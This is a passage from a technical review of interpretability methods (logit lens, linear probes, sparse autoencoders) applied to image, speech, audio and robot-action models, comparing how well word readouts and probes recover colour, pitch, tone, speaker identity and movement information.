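A gap between the two regions doesn't by itself mean that words lose information. If every visual token were a text state plus the same offset, subtracting the offset would close the gap, and the success of z-scoring suggests that part of the gap is of this kind. The gap is also consistent with the finding by Saini's team that visual tokens lean too heavily towards language, because visual tokens can share a few dominant directions with text and still differ from it in most others.

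### Is the information missing or unused?

When a model calls a red traffic light green, it may have failed to encode the colour, or it may have encoded "red" and not used it. In *Encoded but Unused* (2026), Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues tried to measure how often each happens. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs.

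Their method, VELens, applies the logit lens to the visual tokens inside the object's outline or bounding box, but ignores which words come first overall. For each token and layer it computes

score = share of competing words that rank below the correct word.

For a red car, the competing words are the other ten colours on a fixed list. If "red" ranks above nine of them, the score is 0.9, even if "red" ranks only 3,000th in the whole vocabulary. VELens averages the scores over the object's tokens and gives the averages from all layers to a small classifier trained on labelled examples. The table compares VELens with two alternatives by area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a method scores a true property above a false one. Guessing would give 0.5.

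| Method | LLaVA: colour | LLaVA: material | LLaVA: shape | Qwen: colour | Qwen: material | Qwen: shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank among competing words (VELens) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Highest probability of the word | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

Word scores do as well as a probe, or slightly better, when the property has a name and the alternatives are known. Any advantage is probably because a classifier with one number per layer is easier to train than a probe with thousands of inputs, since the scores can't contain more information than the hidden states they come from. The weak results in the last row show that the information is much more in how the words rank against each other than in whether any one of them is likely.

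Veikherman and colleagues counted a model as having encoded the answer only if they also found evidence of the object itself, and a method based on attention worked best for finding it. They found evidence of both the object and the correct property in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. By this estimate, most errors happen because the model doesn't use information it has encoded.

The detector makes mistakes, so the researchers also calculated a lower bound. They added noise to the object in each picture and measured how often the detector then missed the evidence:

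unused share ≥ 1 − (miss rate on original pictures) / (miss rate on noisy pictures).

For LLaVA, the published figures imply miss rates of 15.6% and about 69%, which gives a bound of 77.5%. The bound for Qwen is 61.0%. Both bounds depend on the assumption that the detector misses evidence at least as often when the model has failed to encode it as when the object is noisy. This assumption sounds plausible, but nobody can check it directly, because nobody knows in which pictures the evidence is absent.

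Some of the errors may also be disagreements about labels. The researchers merged similar colours, so an "off white" object counts as gray and an "ivory" one as white. If a model calls an off-white wall white, its answer counts as wrong, and a detector may well find evidence for "gray". LLaVA got about 39% of these fairly simple questions wrong, a rate high enough that it could include such cases.

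The best support for the diagnosis comes from an intervention in which the researchers increased attention from the text positions to the object's visual tokens. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the detector had found evidence, compared with 12% of the others, and made 4.7% of the correct answers wrong. So the detector finds something relevant to the failure. But about three-quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained, and the intervention boosted everything in the object's tokens, not just the named colour or material.

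### Position, number, depth, texture and faces

Veikherman and colleagues chose colour, material and shape because each can be determined from the object's own region alone. They point out that finding a cat in one place and a dog in another does not establish which one the model represents as on the left. A map of patch words can hide this problem, because the researcher places the word "cat" on the left of the picture whether or not the hidden state encodes a position.

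The visual tokens from the connector trained on "top" and "bottom" shared none of their five nearest neighbours with those from the connector trained on captions, which suggests that position can be represented in ways that captions barely match. The maps that models draw of a scene also leave out much of the spatial information that Dan's probes recovered from the hidden states. Someone looking only at object names would not learn where the model places things.

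Counting has a similar problem, because a count describes the whole picture rather than any one patch. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that a probe combining all the visual tokens could recover object counts at the input of Qwen3.5-27B's language model. The paper concludes that the model has trouble using the counts, but doesn't establish where inside the model this happens.

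The correct count can reach the position where the model prepares its answer, and the model can still answer wrongly. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses pictures with unusual numbers of things, where language suggests the usual number. A dog with five legs would be an example. When the models gave the usual number, probes at the last position of the prompt had strongly favoured the true count at some middle layer in 49.8% of cases for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 62.5% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

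A word readout can show a number that the model isn't using. Neo and colleagues found number words on background patches in a picture of apples, as if the model had stored the count there. When they replaced those tokens with an average token, the model's description stayed the same and the number words still appeared. They concluded that these words may be an artefact of the language model's processing. A probe, by contrast, finds a count that the model fails to report.

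Probe results for depth have better controls than most word readouts. Zou and Marttinen kept the question and the positions of the objects' tokens fixed but replaced the photograph with a grey image. The accuracy of their depth probe on Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 82.6% to 40.3%, so the probe relied on the picture. In rendered scenes, accuracy at reading the order of two objects rose from 74.0% before the connector to 99.7% at the language model's input. They did not compare the probe with a word readout. A fair comparison would score "near" against "far" on the same tokens and repeat the test with the grey image.

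Shape and texture words each make up less than 1% of LatentLens's matches, and colour words fall from 5 or 6% in early layers to about 3% in late ones. The models probably encode more texture than these figures suggest. The logit lens found the diamond pattern on the sweater, and VELens could distinguish wood from metal very well once it compared only words for materials. Texture words may be rare among LatentLens's matches just because object names take up most of the top five.

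Evidence is scarcest for faces. On a child's face, Neo and colleagues found "look" and "gaz" (the start of "gaze") as well as "face", so patches can give words for what a face is doing. No one seems to have compared a word readout with a probe for expression or identity. Identity would be an especially hard test for words, because two strangers who are both young women with brown hair might get the same list of nearest words, even though a probe could learn to tell their photographs apart.

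## Speech and other sound read as words

Speech should be the easiest sound to read as words, because it contains them. A recording of someone saying "lime" has one correct transcript, while a patch of lawn in an image could be read as "grass", "green" or "garden". Researchers can therefore test a word readout strictly against the transcript, then examine how it handles tone of voice, timing and everything else a listener can hear.

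### Spoken words that become text inside the model

Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, studied models that can continue speech with more speech. The models' vocabulary contains ordinary text tokens and 500 discrete speech units. Some of the training data switches between the two mid-sentence. For example, "the monkey climbed" might appear as text, the next few words as speech units, and "tree" as text again. Each word appears in only one form, and the models are trained only to predict the next token, not to transcribe speech.

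The researchers wrote 282 short prompts, each with one obvious ending, such as "The capital of France is", and turned them into speech with a synthesiser. They then applied the logit lens to the hidden state at every speech unit. In a model based on Llama 3.2 3B, speech units had most of the probability in layers 0 to 2, text tokens in layers 2 to 25, and speech units again in layers 26 to 28. With written prompts, text tokens dominated throughout. The vocabulary has far more text tokens than speech units, which could by itself raise text's share, but the pattern remained when the researchers counted only the top 200 tokens.

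The text tokens in the middle layers could still be the wrong ones, so Sternberg and colleagues checked whether each spoken word appeared in the lens's top ten at any of the word's speech units, in any layer. In the Llama-based model, 61.9% of words did. Sometimes the top ten even included a word nobody had spoken, such as "London" during "The capital of the United Kingdom is".

As in the iLens tests on images, the right word can appear in many places under this criterion, almost 1,700 for a typical word of six speech units. To measure how much of the success was luck, the researchers scored 20 other words of similar frequency for each spoken word in the same way. These control words appeared much less often. But the spoken word is readable in only a few places. When the researchers checked only a word's last speech unit, recovery fell to 33.9%.

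Some of the errors also suggest that the text builds up from the sound as the word unfolds. On recordings of single words, the lens gave "why" partway through "white" and read "lime" as "line".

### Three readouts of the same states

Sternberg and colleagues also used LatentLens and a linear probe on the same models. For LatentLens, they averaged each word's hidden states over many written sentences and looked for the averages closest to the speech states. For the probe, they trained a linear classifier at each layer on five million speech-unit positions, each labelled with the word being spoken. The table gives the percentage of spoken words that appeared among the top ten, for the synthetic prompts and for 2,100 natural recordings. Each fraction is the share of training tokens that came from mixed speech and text.

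| Model | Speech | Logit lens | LatentLens | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 1/3 mixed | Synthetic | 61.9 | 68.1 | 87.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 1/3 mixed | Natural | 71.7 | 40.3 | 89.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, 1/3 mixed | Synthetic | 32.9 | 58.7 | 87.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, 1/3 mixed | Natural | 40.8 | 43.6 | 88.0 |

On synthetic speech, someone using only the logit lens would conclude that the Qwen model fails to identify two-thirds of the words. The probe, a linear classifier, finds most of those words. The gap of 54 percentage points between the two methods measures how often the probe can recover a word that the model's own output directions don't reveal.

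As with image patches, part of the difference could come from the lists of candidate words. The logit lens ranks the whole vocabulary, the probe chooses among about 10,000 frequent tokens plus the tested words, and LatentLens compares only the words in its store. The control words show how often a method finds a word by luck. On synthetic speech in the Qwen model, LatentLens "recovered" 15.7% of them and the probe 3.5%. So luck may explain some of LatentLens's lead over the logit lens, but not the probe's lead.

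A more serious worry is that the probe itself may have learned to recognise speech. The hidden states might preserve the sounds in "lime" without anything in the model connecting them with the word, and five million labelled examples could teach the probe that connection. The control words don't rule this out, because they only show that the probe isn't guessing common words. The probe worked best in the middle layers, which is some evidence against this worry, since the sounds were there from the start. But each early state covers only a fraction of a word, and even a model that never forms words would need a few layers to combine the fractions.

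On natural speech, the probe for the Qwen model had the next word among its top ten 56.7% of the time, compared with 16.5% for the logit lens. Some of this difference may come from the probe's own training data, because a classifier that can recognise "United" can learn from that data that "States" often follows, whether or not the model has predicted it.

A good control would be to train the same probe on a model in which the logit lens finds almost no words. If the probe still recovered 87%, its success would be little evidence of text-like states. Sternberg and colleagues trained such models but used only the logit lens on them.

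### Readability depends on training

The researchers trained seven versions of Llama 3.2 3B that differed in their starting point and training data. The table gives the percentage of spoken words that the logit lens recovered on the synthetic prompts.

| Starting point | Training data | Words recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Trained text model | Speech, text and 1/3 mixed | 48.8 |
| Trained text model | Speech, text and 2/3 mixed | 49.1 |
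| Trained text model | Speech, text and 5/6 mixed | 2.7 |
| Trained text model | Speech and text, never mixed | 3.8 |
| Trained text model | Speech only | 0.2 |
| Random weights | Speech and text, never mixed | 5.8 |
| Random weights | Speech, text and 1/3 mixed | 2.2 |

Words become readable only when a model starts out knowing text and is then trained on a moderate amount of mixed data. The collapse at 5/6 is odd. The researchers suggest that too much mixing leaves too little pure speech and pure text, but they have only one model at that setting. Some variation between training runs is normal. The model in the first row repeats the recipe of the released model, which scored 61.9%, and their scores differ by 13 points. That difference is small compared with the fall from 49% to 3%.

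The model trained further on speech alone presumably still distinguishes one spoken word from another, because otherwise it could not continue speech sensibly, but its states no longer line up with text tokens. Failing to read a word from a model's states is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't recognised it.

Models whose internal states contained more readable words tended to know more facts when tested in speech, with a rank correlation of 0.70 across models. For example, they more often gave "The color of a banana is yellow" a higher probability than the same sentence ending in "red". The models may use their text-like states to retrieve facts, but a model that starts from text will also have more readable words and know more facts. The researchers did not alter the states to see whether the answers changed.

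### Pitch and the identity of a speaker

A transcript leaves out who is speaking and how. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, B. S. and colleagues (2026) looked for this information in Gemma-4-12B, which has no separate audio encoder. The model cuts the waveform into 40-millisecond pieces, and a single linear map turns each piece into a vector for the language model. Any more complex processing has to happen in the language model's 48 layers.

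The researchers trained linear probes on 4,620 recordings of people reading sentences. The probe for pitch failed at the input, with an R² of −0.02, but reached 0.93 by layer 4. The probe for loudness reached 0.94 at layer 5. At layer 6, a probe identified the speaker from several hundred known speakers with 99.7% accuracy, where chance would be 0.2%. Probes trained on shuffled labels failed, so the real probes' accuracy wasn't just a result of having thousands of inputs to fit.

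Much of this information became hard to recover in later layers. Accuracy at identifying the speaker fell to 1.6% by layer 24 and was close to chance at the end. The score for pitch fell more slowly, to 0.46 at layer 24 and 0.24 at layer 48. The speaker's gender stayed almost perfectly recoverable throughout.

A word readout would probably have found "female" and missed nearly everything else. The vocabulary has no token for a stranger's voice, and "high" is much less precise than a pitch of 212 hertz. The logit lens also tends to work best in late layers, where the speaker's identity had become hard to recover. Not every model loses speaker identity this way, though. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that it becomes harder to recover towards the last layers in speech models tuned to transcribe, but easier in the untuned model and in one tuned to identify speakers.

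### Attributes that do have names

Gender, language and emotion give word readouts a better chance, because each has a short list of labels. Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *AudioLens*, applied the logit lens to three audio language models with 500 recordings for each of four attributes. They didn't read the states at the audio positions. Instead they gave the model the recording and a prompt ending in, for example, "The speaker's gender is", and read the state at "is". A layer's score was

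score = share of recordings for which the correct label outranks the other labels.

At the last layer, this score is simply the model's accuracy, which the table gives in percent, averaged over three wordings of the prompt.

| Attribute | Number of labels | DeSTA2 | Qwen-Audio | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's gender | 2 | 85.0 | 67.5 | 86.2 |
| Language | 8 | 91.5 | 88.7 | 90.5 |
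| Emotion | 5 | 33.5 | 43.2 | 64.4 |
| Animal making the sound | 9 | 18.7 | 68.2 | 88.8 |

Yang and colleagues also calculated the average layer at which the correct label stood out, giving more weight to layers with scores further above chance. Gender stood out earliest, at about layers 24 to 26, and emotion latest, at about layers 29 to 31. Accuracy was mostly higher for attributes that stood out earlier, though gender was an exception in the two Qwen models.

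They then split the recordings by whether the model's answer was right. For right answers, the score generally rose with depth. For wrong answers, it peaked at some layer and then dropped sharply, which they interpret as later layers degrading good information. But the split guarantees much of this pattern, because the last layer must by definition score 100% on the right answers and 0% on the wrong ones. Only the height of the earlier peak is informative, and only if it is well above chance.

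An intervention gives better support. To improve DeSTA2's weak animal recognition, the researchers found the layer with the highest score on wrong answers and added its state to the state five layers later. Accuracy rose by 16.3% in relative terms, more than with randomly chosen layers. If DeSTA2 started near its average accuracy of 18.7%, that is a gain of about three percentage points, at the best of several strengths they tried. So the earlier layer contained something useful, but the effect is modest.

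What *AudioLens* can show about sound is limited by where it reads the model's states. When the researchers stopped the last token from attending to the audio, scores usually fell a lot, so the model gets the attribute from the audio states when it has to answer. A label at "is" may therefore appear only because the prompt required it. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) finds that in the late layers of two other models, the logit lens at the last position almost perfectly matches the model's upcoming output. Neither result shows whether the states over the recording would give "sad" or "dog".

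### Timing

Some speech models listen and speak at the same time, so they have to keep track of whose turn it is. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* measures this without looking for a word such as "listening". The researchers used the logit lens to calculate two numbers from a hidden state h:

listening score = P(user's next audio token | h),

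speaking score = ½ [P(model's audio token | h) + P(model's text token | h)].

In the model PersonaPlex, the listening score was high in the intermediate layers while a user spoke, and the speaking score rose once the user finished. But when a user interrupted the model, the listening score took about 0.6 seconds to recover, a delay the researchers call "state inertia".

To see whether it mattered, the researchers interrupted models with questions whose first word was essential, such as "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?" PersonaPlex answered 49% of these questions correctly when it had been silent and 28% when it had been talking. The researchers then took the average difference between listening and speaking states and added it to the model's states for a few steps at the start of each interruption. Correct answers rose to 45%, and replies that mentioned the first word rose from 40%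 to 72%. Two other models also improved.

The difference between the two states can thus be read, and changing it changes what the model does. But a list of top words would show this difference only indirectly, to someone who noticed whose next words were on it. No list would show the delay, because it appears only when one compares states over time.

### Sounds that mean nothing

Most people who hear the invented words "bouba" and "kiki" match the first to a rounded shape and the second to a pointed one. In *Hearing Like Humans?*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this effect to test how models hear sounds that have no dictionary meaning. They played 536 invented words to eight models, which rated how rounded and how pointed each one sounded on a scale from 1 to 7. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.47, while the highest correlation possible, given how consistent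 the human ratings were, was 0.84. Three models' ratings showed no significant correlation with people's.

The models' ratings also barely reflected spectral tilt, the best predictor of people's ratings. Spectral tilt is how quickly a sound's energy falls off towards high frequencies. Differences in tilt between words correlated at 0.43 with differences in people's ratings, but at no more than 0.06 with differences in any model's ratings.

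Tsai and colleagues looked for the cause by applying a logit lens to Qwen3-Omni, the best model, and tracking the probabilities of the digits 1 to 7 at the last position. No digit stood out in about the first 90% of the layers. The digits that appeared after that were nearly the same for words that people had rated low as for words they had rated high. When the model was given pictures of shapes instead of sounds, the digits were near 1 for the least rounded shapes and 6 or 7 for the most rounded.

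The researchers conclude that the weakness is in how the model represents speech. That may be right, but the lens can't distinguish between a model that has lost the spectral tilt and one that encodes it without connecting it with roundness. The long silence isn't evidence for either, because it was the same for pictures, which the model rates well. A probe for spectral tilt at the audio positions would show whether the model encodes it. Gemma's early layers encode pitch and loudness very well, so it would not be surprising if Qwen3-Omni encoded the tilt too.

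### Music and noise

Music has a more exact vocabulary for pitch than speech has for tone of voice. Middle C is C4, and the next key up on a piano is C#4. But pitch is continuous, and a singer who is slightly sharp of middle C still gets the label "C4". *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) has to divide pitch into notes, and loudness and brightness into equal bins, before it can name anything.

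Sparse autoencoders are networks that rebuild a hidden state from a few features out of a large learned set. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025) applies them to MusicGen, a model that generates music. MusicGen outputs audio tokens, so a logit lens on it would return those tokens instead of words. *From Isolated Feature to Orbits* (2026) notes that probes recover genre, emotion and pitch from music models, and that autoencoders have found features for timbre and texture. *AR&D* (2026) names features in an audio language model by captioning the clips that activate each feature most and summarising the captions, so the names can miss anything the captions leave out.

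Nobody seems to have compared a word readout with a probe on the same states for background noise, or for music inside audio language models. The animal-sound experiments in *AudioLens* come closest, but their prompt asked for an animal.

### Does "angry" name a tone of voice?

When a readout returns "angry" from a recording, the word may come from what the speaker said. Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, tested this on models' spoken-tone descriptions, using recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispering. One model, Chroma-4B, described "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven, even when the speaker whispered or laughed. To measure this tendency, the researchers calculated

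content share = I(tone; text) / (I(tone; text) + I(tone; style)),

where I(tone; text) measures how well the sentence predicts the model's description, on a scale from 0 to 1, and I(tone; style) does the same for the speaking style. The share was 0.98 for Qwen2-Audio, 0.84 for Chroma and 0.27 for Qwen2.5-Omni. These values are biased upwards, because there are many more sentences than styles. When the researchers grouped the sentences into seven clusters, the shares fell to 0.79, 0.32 and 0.02. The order is the same, but only Qwen2-Audio still looks driven mainly by the words.

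Yet Qwen2-Audio's hidden states contain the style. Linear probes identified it 78 to 80% of the time at every layer of the language model, for speakers not in the probes' training data. The model's descriptions were right 19.7% of the time, not far above the 14.3% expected from guessing. Some of this gap arises because the probes chose among the seven styles, while the model answered an open question, and few people would describe a voice as "enunciated". Qwen2.5-Omni called one sad recording "sleepy", which doesn't match the label but is a fair description of slow, quiet speech.

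Even a model that responds to the voice may use "angry" only for obvious cases. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, gave eight models synthetic speech in a neutral or mildly frustrated voice and asked them to judge only the tone. Seven of the eight had detected anger in 73 to 100% of recordings by actors. But with neutral wording, none of them labelled more than 3.1% of the mildly frustrated clips as frustrated. People who heard excerpts of such clips labelled 56% of the frustrated ones and 25% of the neutral ones as frustrated, so the difference was subtle but audible.

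Probes could also detect the difference inside two open models. In the audio encoders, they picked the frustrated clip from a matched pair 67% and 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. At the position where the model answers, their accuracy fell to 61% and 54%. A frustrated voice made the models more likely to report frustration when the wording was frustrated too, but it was not enough to produce the label without help from the words.

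Sounds without words are also hard for audio models. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025), five older models correctly named the emotion in laughs, sighs and similar sounds only 16 to 23% of the time. Always choosing the most common emotion would have been right 33% of the time.

These experiments separate words from voice in what models report, but the same has not been done for lists of nearest words at audio positions. A test would need the same sentence in several tones and several sentences in the same tone. If "angry" appeared for the same sentence whatever the tone, it would be part of the transcript's meaning. If it appeared for the same tone whatever the sentence, it would name a category of tone, and a quiet, clipped complaint could still get the same word as a shout.

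## Robot actions that have no words

People often put sounds and pictures into words, but they rarely describe a movement precisely enough for someone else to repeat it. When a robot takes a cup from a person's hand, "grasp" describes its plan well but fits both a gentle grip and a crushing one. Force, angle and timing determine whether the hand gets hurt. Vision-language-action models produce such movements in two ways, and word readouts have different problems with each.

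### Movements written as tokens

OpenVLA writes each movement as seven tokens, which reuse old entries in Llama 2's vocabulary. *OpenVLA* explains that the tokenizer reserves only 100 places for new tokens, too few for the 256 action bins. Training counted errors only on these action tokens. If a logit lens prints an entry's old text, that text has nothing to do with the movement.

Researchers can print the value of the bin instead, but a value such as 0.428 is still ambiguous because the same 256 tokens serve for all seven numbers in an action. Three of the numbers shift the hand, three rotate it, and one opens or closes the gripper. Together they can encode 256⁷ different movements, about 7 × 10¹⁶, and "grasp" would fit a huge number of them. None of the seven numbers is a force, and how hard the gripper presses also depends on the robot's motor control and on what is between its fingers.

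*ContextVLA* (2025) describes a more compact scheme called FAST. It converts a short sequence of movements into frequencies, rounds the results, merges common combinations into tokens, and assigns the tokens to unused entries in the vocabulary. Each token represents part of a pattern over time, so it may not correspond to any single movement.

### Movements from a separate module

π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, and GR00T N1.7, from NVIDIA, don't write movements as vocabulary tokens. In each, a VLM processes the images and the instruction, and a second network, the action module, uses its hidden states to generate movements. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, explain how these modules learn. Each training example blends a recorded movement with random noise,

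blend = (1 − t) × noise + t × movement,

where t lies between 0 and 1. From the blend, the module learns to predict the difference between the movement and the noise. To act, it starts from pure noise and takes several small steps in the predicted direction. The result is a series of numbers, and the module never calculates a score for any word.

The logit lens still works on the VLM, but it may not be defined in the action module. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports that in a small model called SmolVLA, the VLM's hidden states have 960 numbers and the action module's have 480. The VLM's unembedding matrix therefore doesn't fit the action module's states. A researcher could train a translation between the two sets of states, but nothing in the action module's training determines which words that translation should return.

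These states are more naturally read as movements. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built an "action lens", which applies the model's own final action step to states from earlier layers. They used it to compare the movements predicted before and after the instruction was changed. A random sentence generally changed the predictions most, the name of another visible object changed them less, and the name of an absent object changed them least. The lens shows that the instruction affects the movement, but the size of a change doesn't show whether the arm is heading for the right object.

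Probes can also recover quantities that have no exact word. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) reports that a linear probe on π0.5 can decode how much of a task remains, which a phrase like "almost done" would convey only roughly.

### Steering a robot with labelled neurons

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether word labels inside robot models have anything to do with movement. They worked on models that write movements as tokens, and they labelled neurons instead of hidden states. A feed-forward block adds up fixed vectors, one for each neuron:

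block output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

The input changes the activations a₁, a₂ and so on, but not the vectors v₁, v₂ and so on. Each vector has the same length as a hidden state, so the unembedding matrix can rank words for it. One neuron's top words, for example, included "tough", "strength" and "strong".

The researchers checked whether robot training destroys such meanings by comparing ten random neurons from each layer of a robot model with ten from each layer of PaliGemma, the VLM it came from. They counted a neuron as meaningful if at least four of its top 30 tokens shared a pattern. The two models had similar proportions of meaningful neurons, even though the robot model had been trained to output only actions. Action tokens also appeared among the top 100 tokens in every layer, most often in the last. The model therefore doesn't seem to have separate layers for words and movements.

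The researchers then chose groups of neurons with related labels and held their activations at a fixed value as the robot worked. They tested OpenVLA in simulation on ten long household tasks, with ten attempts at each. The robot's hand moved 27.7% further on average with "fast" neurons switched on than with "slow" ones, and up to 148.5% further in some settings. All ten matched comparisons were statistically significant, but the effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, so at least one comparison apparently showed a slight effect in the opposite direction. In a second experiment, they switched on "up" neurons in different parts of the model. The hand shifted by an average of 0.098 with neurons from all layers, 0.086 with neurons from the later half, and 0.007 with neurons from the earlier half.

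They also tested a real UR5 arm, using a 3-billion-parameter model called π0-FAST. They trained it on 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin into a basket, in which the arm lifted the toy to a low, medium or high position. All the demonstrations had the same instruction, so the lifts weren't labeled by height. The researchers then switched on six neurons whose top words included "low". Over ten attempts, this produced the lowest paths. Switching on "high" neurons or six random neurons made little difference compared with the unmodified model. Adding "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect than switching on the "low" neurons.

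A similar test of speed used 120 demonstrations of putting a toy seal on a plate. "Slow" neurons gave the slowest movements, while "fast" ones had little effect. But the arm carried out only the unmodified model's movements. The researchers used the same camera images to calculate how the altered models would have moved it, so they did not show that the arm could complete the task slowly.

These results are good evidence that some directions with word labels still steer movement, but they don't show that the model controls the arm by reasoning in words. One of the six "slow" neurons has four action tokens among its top ten entries, and one of OpenVLA's "up" neurons has an action token ranked second. Switching on such a neuron directly favours certain movements, whether or not the model uses the idea "slow" or "up". Repeating the experiment with the action-token part of each vector removed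 would show whether the effect comes from the idea or only from the action tokens.

The labels are also imprecise. Two of the six "low" neurons have "high" among their top words, and three of the "slow" neurons are mainly about "safe". Häon and colleagues warn that a group can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". Grant and colleagues sorted neurons in the last layer of π0.5's language model into motion verbs, objects, gripper states, directions and spatial relations. These five groups account for 97% of the layer, so the scheme probably isn't very selective.

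### Changing the plan without redirecting the arm

Words and movements are most likely to share a representation in a model that writes both with the same network and vocabulary. *Says Left, Reaches Right* (Palnitkar and Kurdydyk, 2026) studies such a model, G0.5. The model first writes a plan, such as reaching for a door handle with the right gripper, then a token that selects an arm, then tokens for the movement.

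The researchers swapped the J-lens components for "left" and "right" in the model's hidden states. This flipped the side in 45 of the 51 plans that named one. In 35 test cases, the unmodified model clearly reached with one arm. The swap never redirected the reach to the other arm, though it stopped 11 of the reaches. Changing the word in the instruction redirected 10. The J-lens directions therefore controlled what the model wrote, but the choice of arm depended on something else.

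Much of that seems to be in G0.5's recurrent layers, which carry a running memory from token to token. Forcing the plan and the arm token to the other side redirected only three of the 35 reaches. When the researchers also copied in the recurrent memory from a prompt that named the other hand, the number rose to 21. They tried to read this memory with a version of the J-lens made for recurrent layers, but it failed its basic checks, so nobody knows whether the memory has a readable form. They also examined only the movements in the model's output and did not run them on a robot.

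The J-lens was first fitted on ordinary text. When it was refitted on the model's own action sequences, it returned the same token at 67 to 100% of positions, because one coordinate was large and negative everywhere. So even a shared vocabulary doesn't guarantee that a model's movements can be usefully read as words.

### When the instruction changes

To test how words affect movement, Jiang and colleagues kept a simulated scene the same and asked four models for a different object. The robots still went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3% of trials, and for the newly requested one in 0.5 to 13.0%. Yet probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 identified the requested object almost perfectly, before and after fine-tuning on the robot tasks. This is a fairly easy test, because the probes read the states at the instruction's own tokens, where the object's name had just entered the model. But it does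 show that the name had not disappeared from those states.

Robots can ignore words when the scene makes the task obvious. Grant and colleagues gave the robot model π0.5 an empty instruction. It still succeeded in 31.6% of attempts where each scene suggested a particular object, but in only 5.8% where several goals were possible in the same scene. When told not to do a task, the model did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts.

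*VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (2025) converted internal text states of an earlier model, π0, back into tokens and used them as a new instruction. People couldn't read most of these instructions, but the robot still succeeded about 70% of the time on some sets of tasks. The unreadable text may well encode the task. But one of those sets concerned spatial arrangements, and on that set π0.5 succeeded 55% of the time with no instruction at all, so the scene could explain much of the success.

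Wulff and Cangelosi looked inside the action modules of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and changed the instruction by replacing words with synonyms, using broader terms, reversing directions, naming an absent object, or deleting the whole text. Then they copied internal states from the run with the original instruction into the run with the changed instruction, one layer at a time, and measured how much the error in the predicted movement changed. Because this takes many runs, they estimated most effects from gradients and checked selected layers exactly.

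Both models reacted relatively little when an instruction was reworded or named an object that wasn't there. In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. Both models reacted much more to empty instructions and reversed directions. The effects in GR00T were concentrated in the early layers of the action module, while in π0.5 they were spread over the earliest layers and some later ones.

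Reversing a direction in an instruction to GR00T had some of the largest effects on movement but changed the overall pattern of the model's hidden states comparatively little. Wulff and Cangelosi suspect that words such as "left" and "right" have very similar representations. A readout that describes only the main content of a state could then miss the difference that sends the arm to the other side.

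The results for π0.5 are less certain. Its estimated effects hardly correlated with the exact ones (0.09, compared with 0.95 for GR00T), and for reversed directions they had the opposite sign. The study also measured every prediction against the original demonstration. If the instruction changed from "the left plate" to "the right plate", it would count a robot that correctly turned to the right plate as wrong, just like a confused one. The experiments therefore show that language influences the movement, but not that the models understand the language.

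### Why an average loses the movement

Combining the hidden states behind a robot's movement to get one short description of it can destroy information the robot needs. Grant and colleagues tested this with sparse autoencoders on π0.5, which plans 50 steps at once and has a hidden state for each. One kind of autoencoder rebuilt every state separately, while another averaged the states and put the same rebuilt average in all 50 positions. The table gives the robot's success rate, in percent, when it acted on the rebuilt states.

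| Model | Original states | Rebuilt separately | Rebuilt from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9 | 81.3 | 3.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4 | 80.1 | 7.3 |
| X-VLA | 95.2 | 50.6 | 80.4 |
| SmolVLA | 67.3 | 67.2 | 66.4 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9 | 80.0 | 82.6 |

In π0.5, averaging across steps nearly eliminated success, even though the autoencoder recovered more than 95% of the variance. Averaging can remove information about timing. If a gripper should stay open for 40 steps and close for the last ten, its average position is one-fifth closed, and a robot that holds this position throughout never grips anything. The reconstruction score may not reflect this loss, because the autoencoder was trained to reconstruct the average and can do that very well without preserving any differences between the steps.

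The other three models still worked with averaging, so the problem doesn't affect all robot models. It also depends on how researchers put the result back. In single tests, they kept the original states and added only the autoencoder's edit. Success with averaging then rose from 0% to 73% in OpenVLA-OFT, from 2% to 82% in GR00T and from 3% to 100% in X-VLA. This is compatible with the timing explanation, because the original states keep their differences between steps. But the paper is inconsistent about the high scores for X-VLA and GR00T in the table. Its introduction links them to adding only the edit, while its results section says they come from replacing the states completely.

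Small errors can be just as harmful when a model outputs movements as tokens. In the original OpenVLA, autoencoders recovered 87 to 96% of the variance without averaging, yet success fell to 0% at every layer except the last. A slight error can push a number into the wrong bin, and each token affects the next. A verbal description that captured 95% of a state could therefore be useless for moving an arm.

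### The right plan in the wrong place

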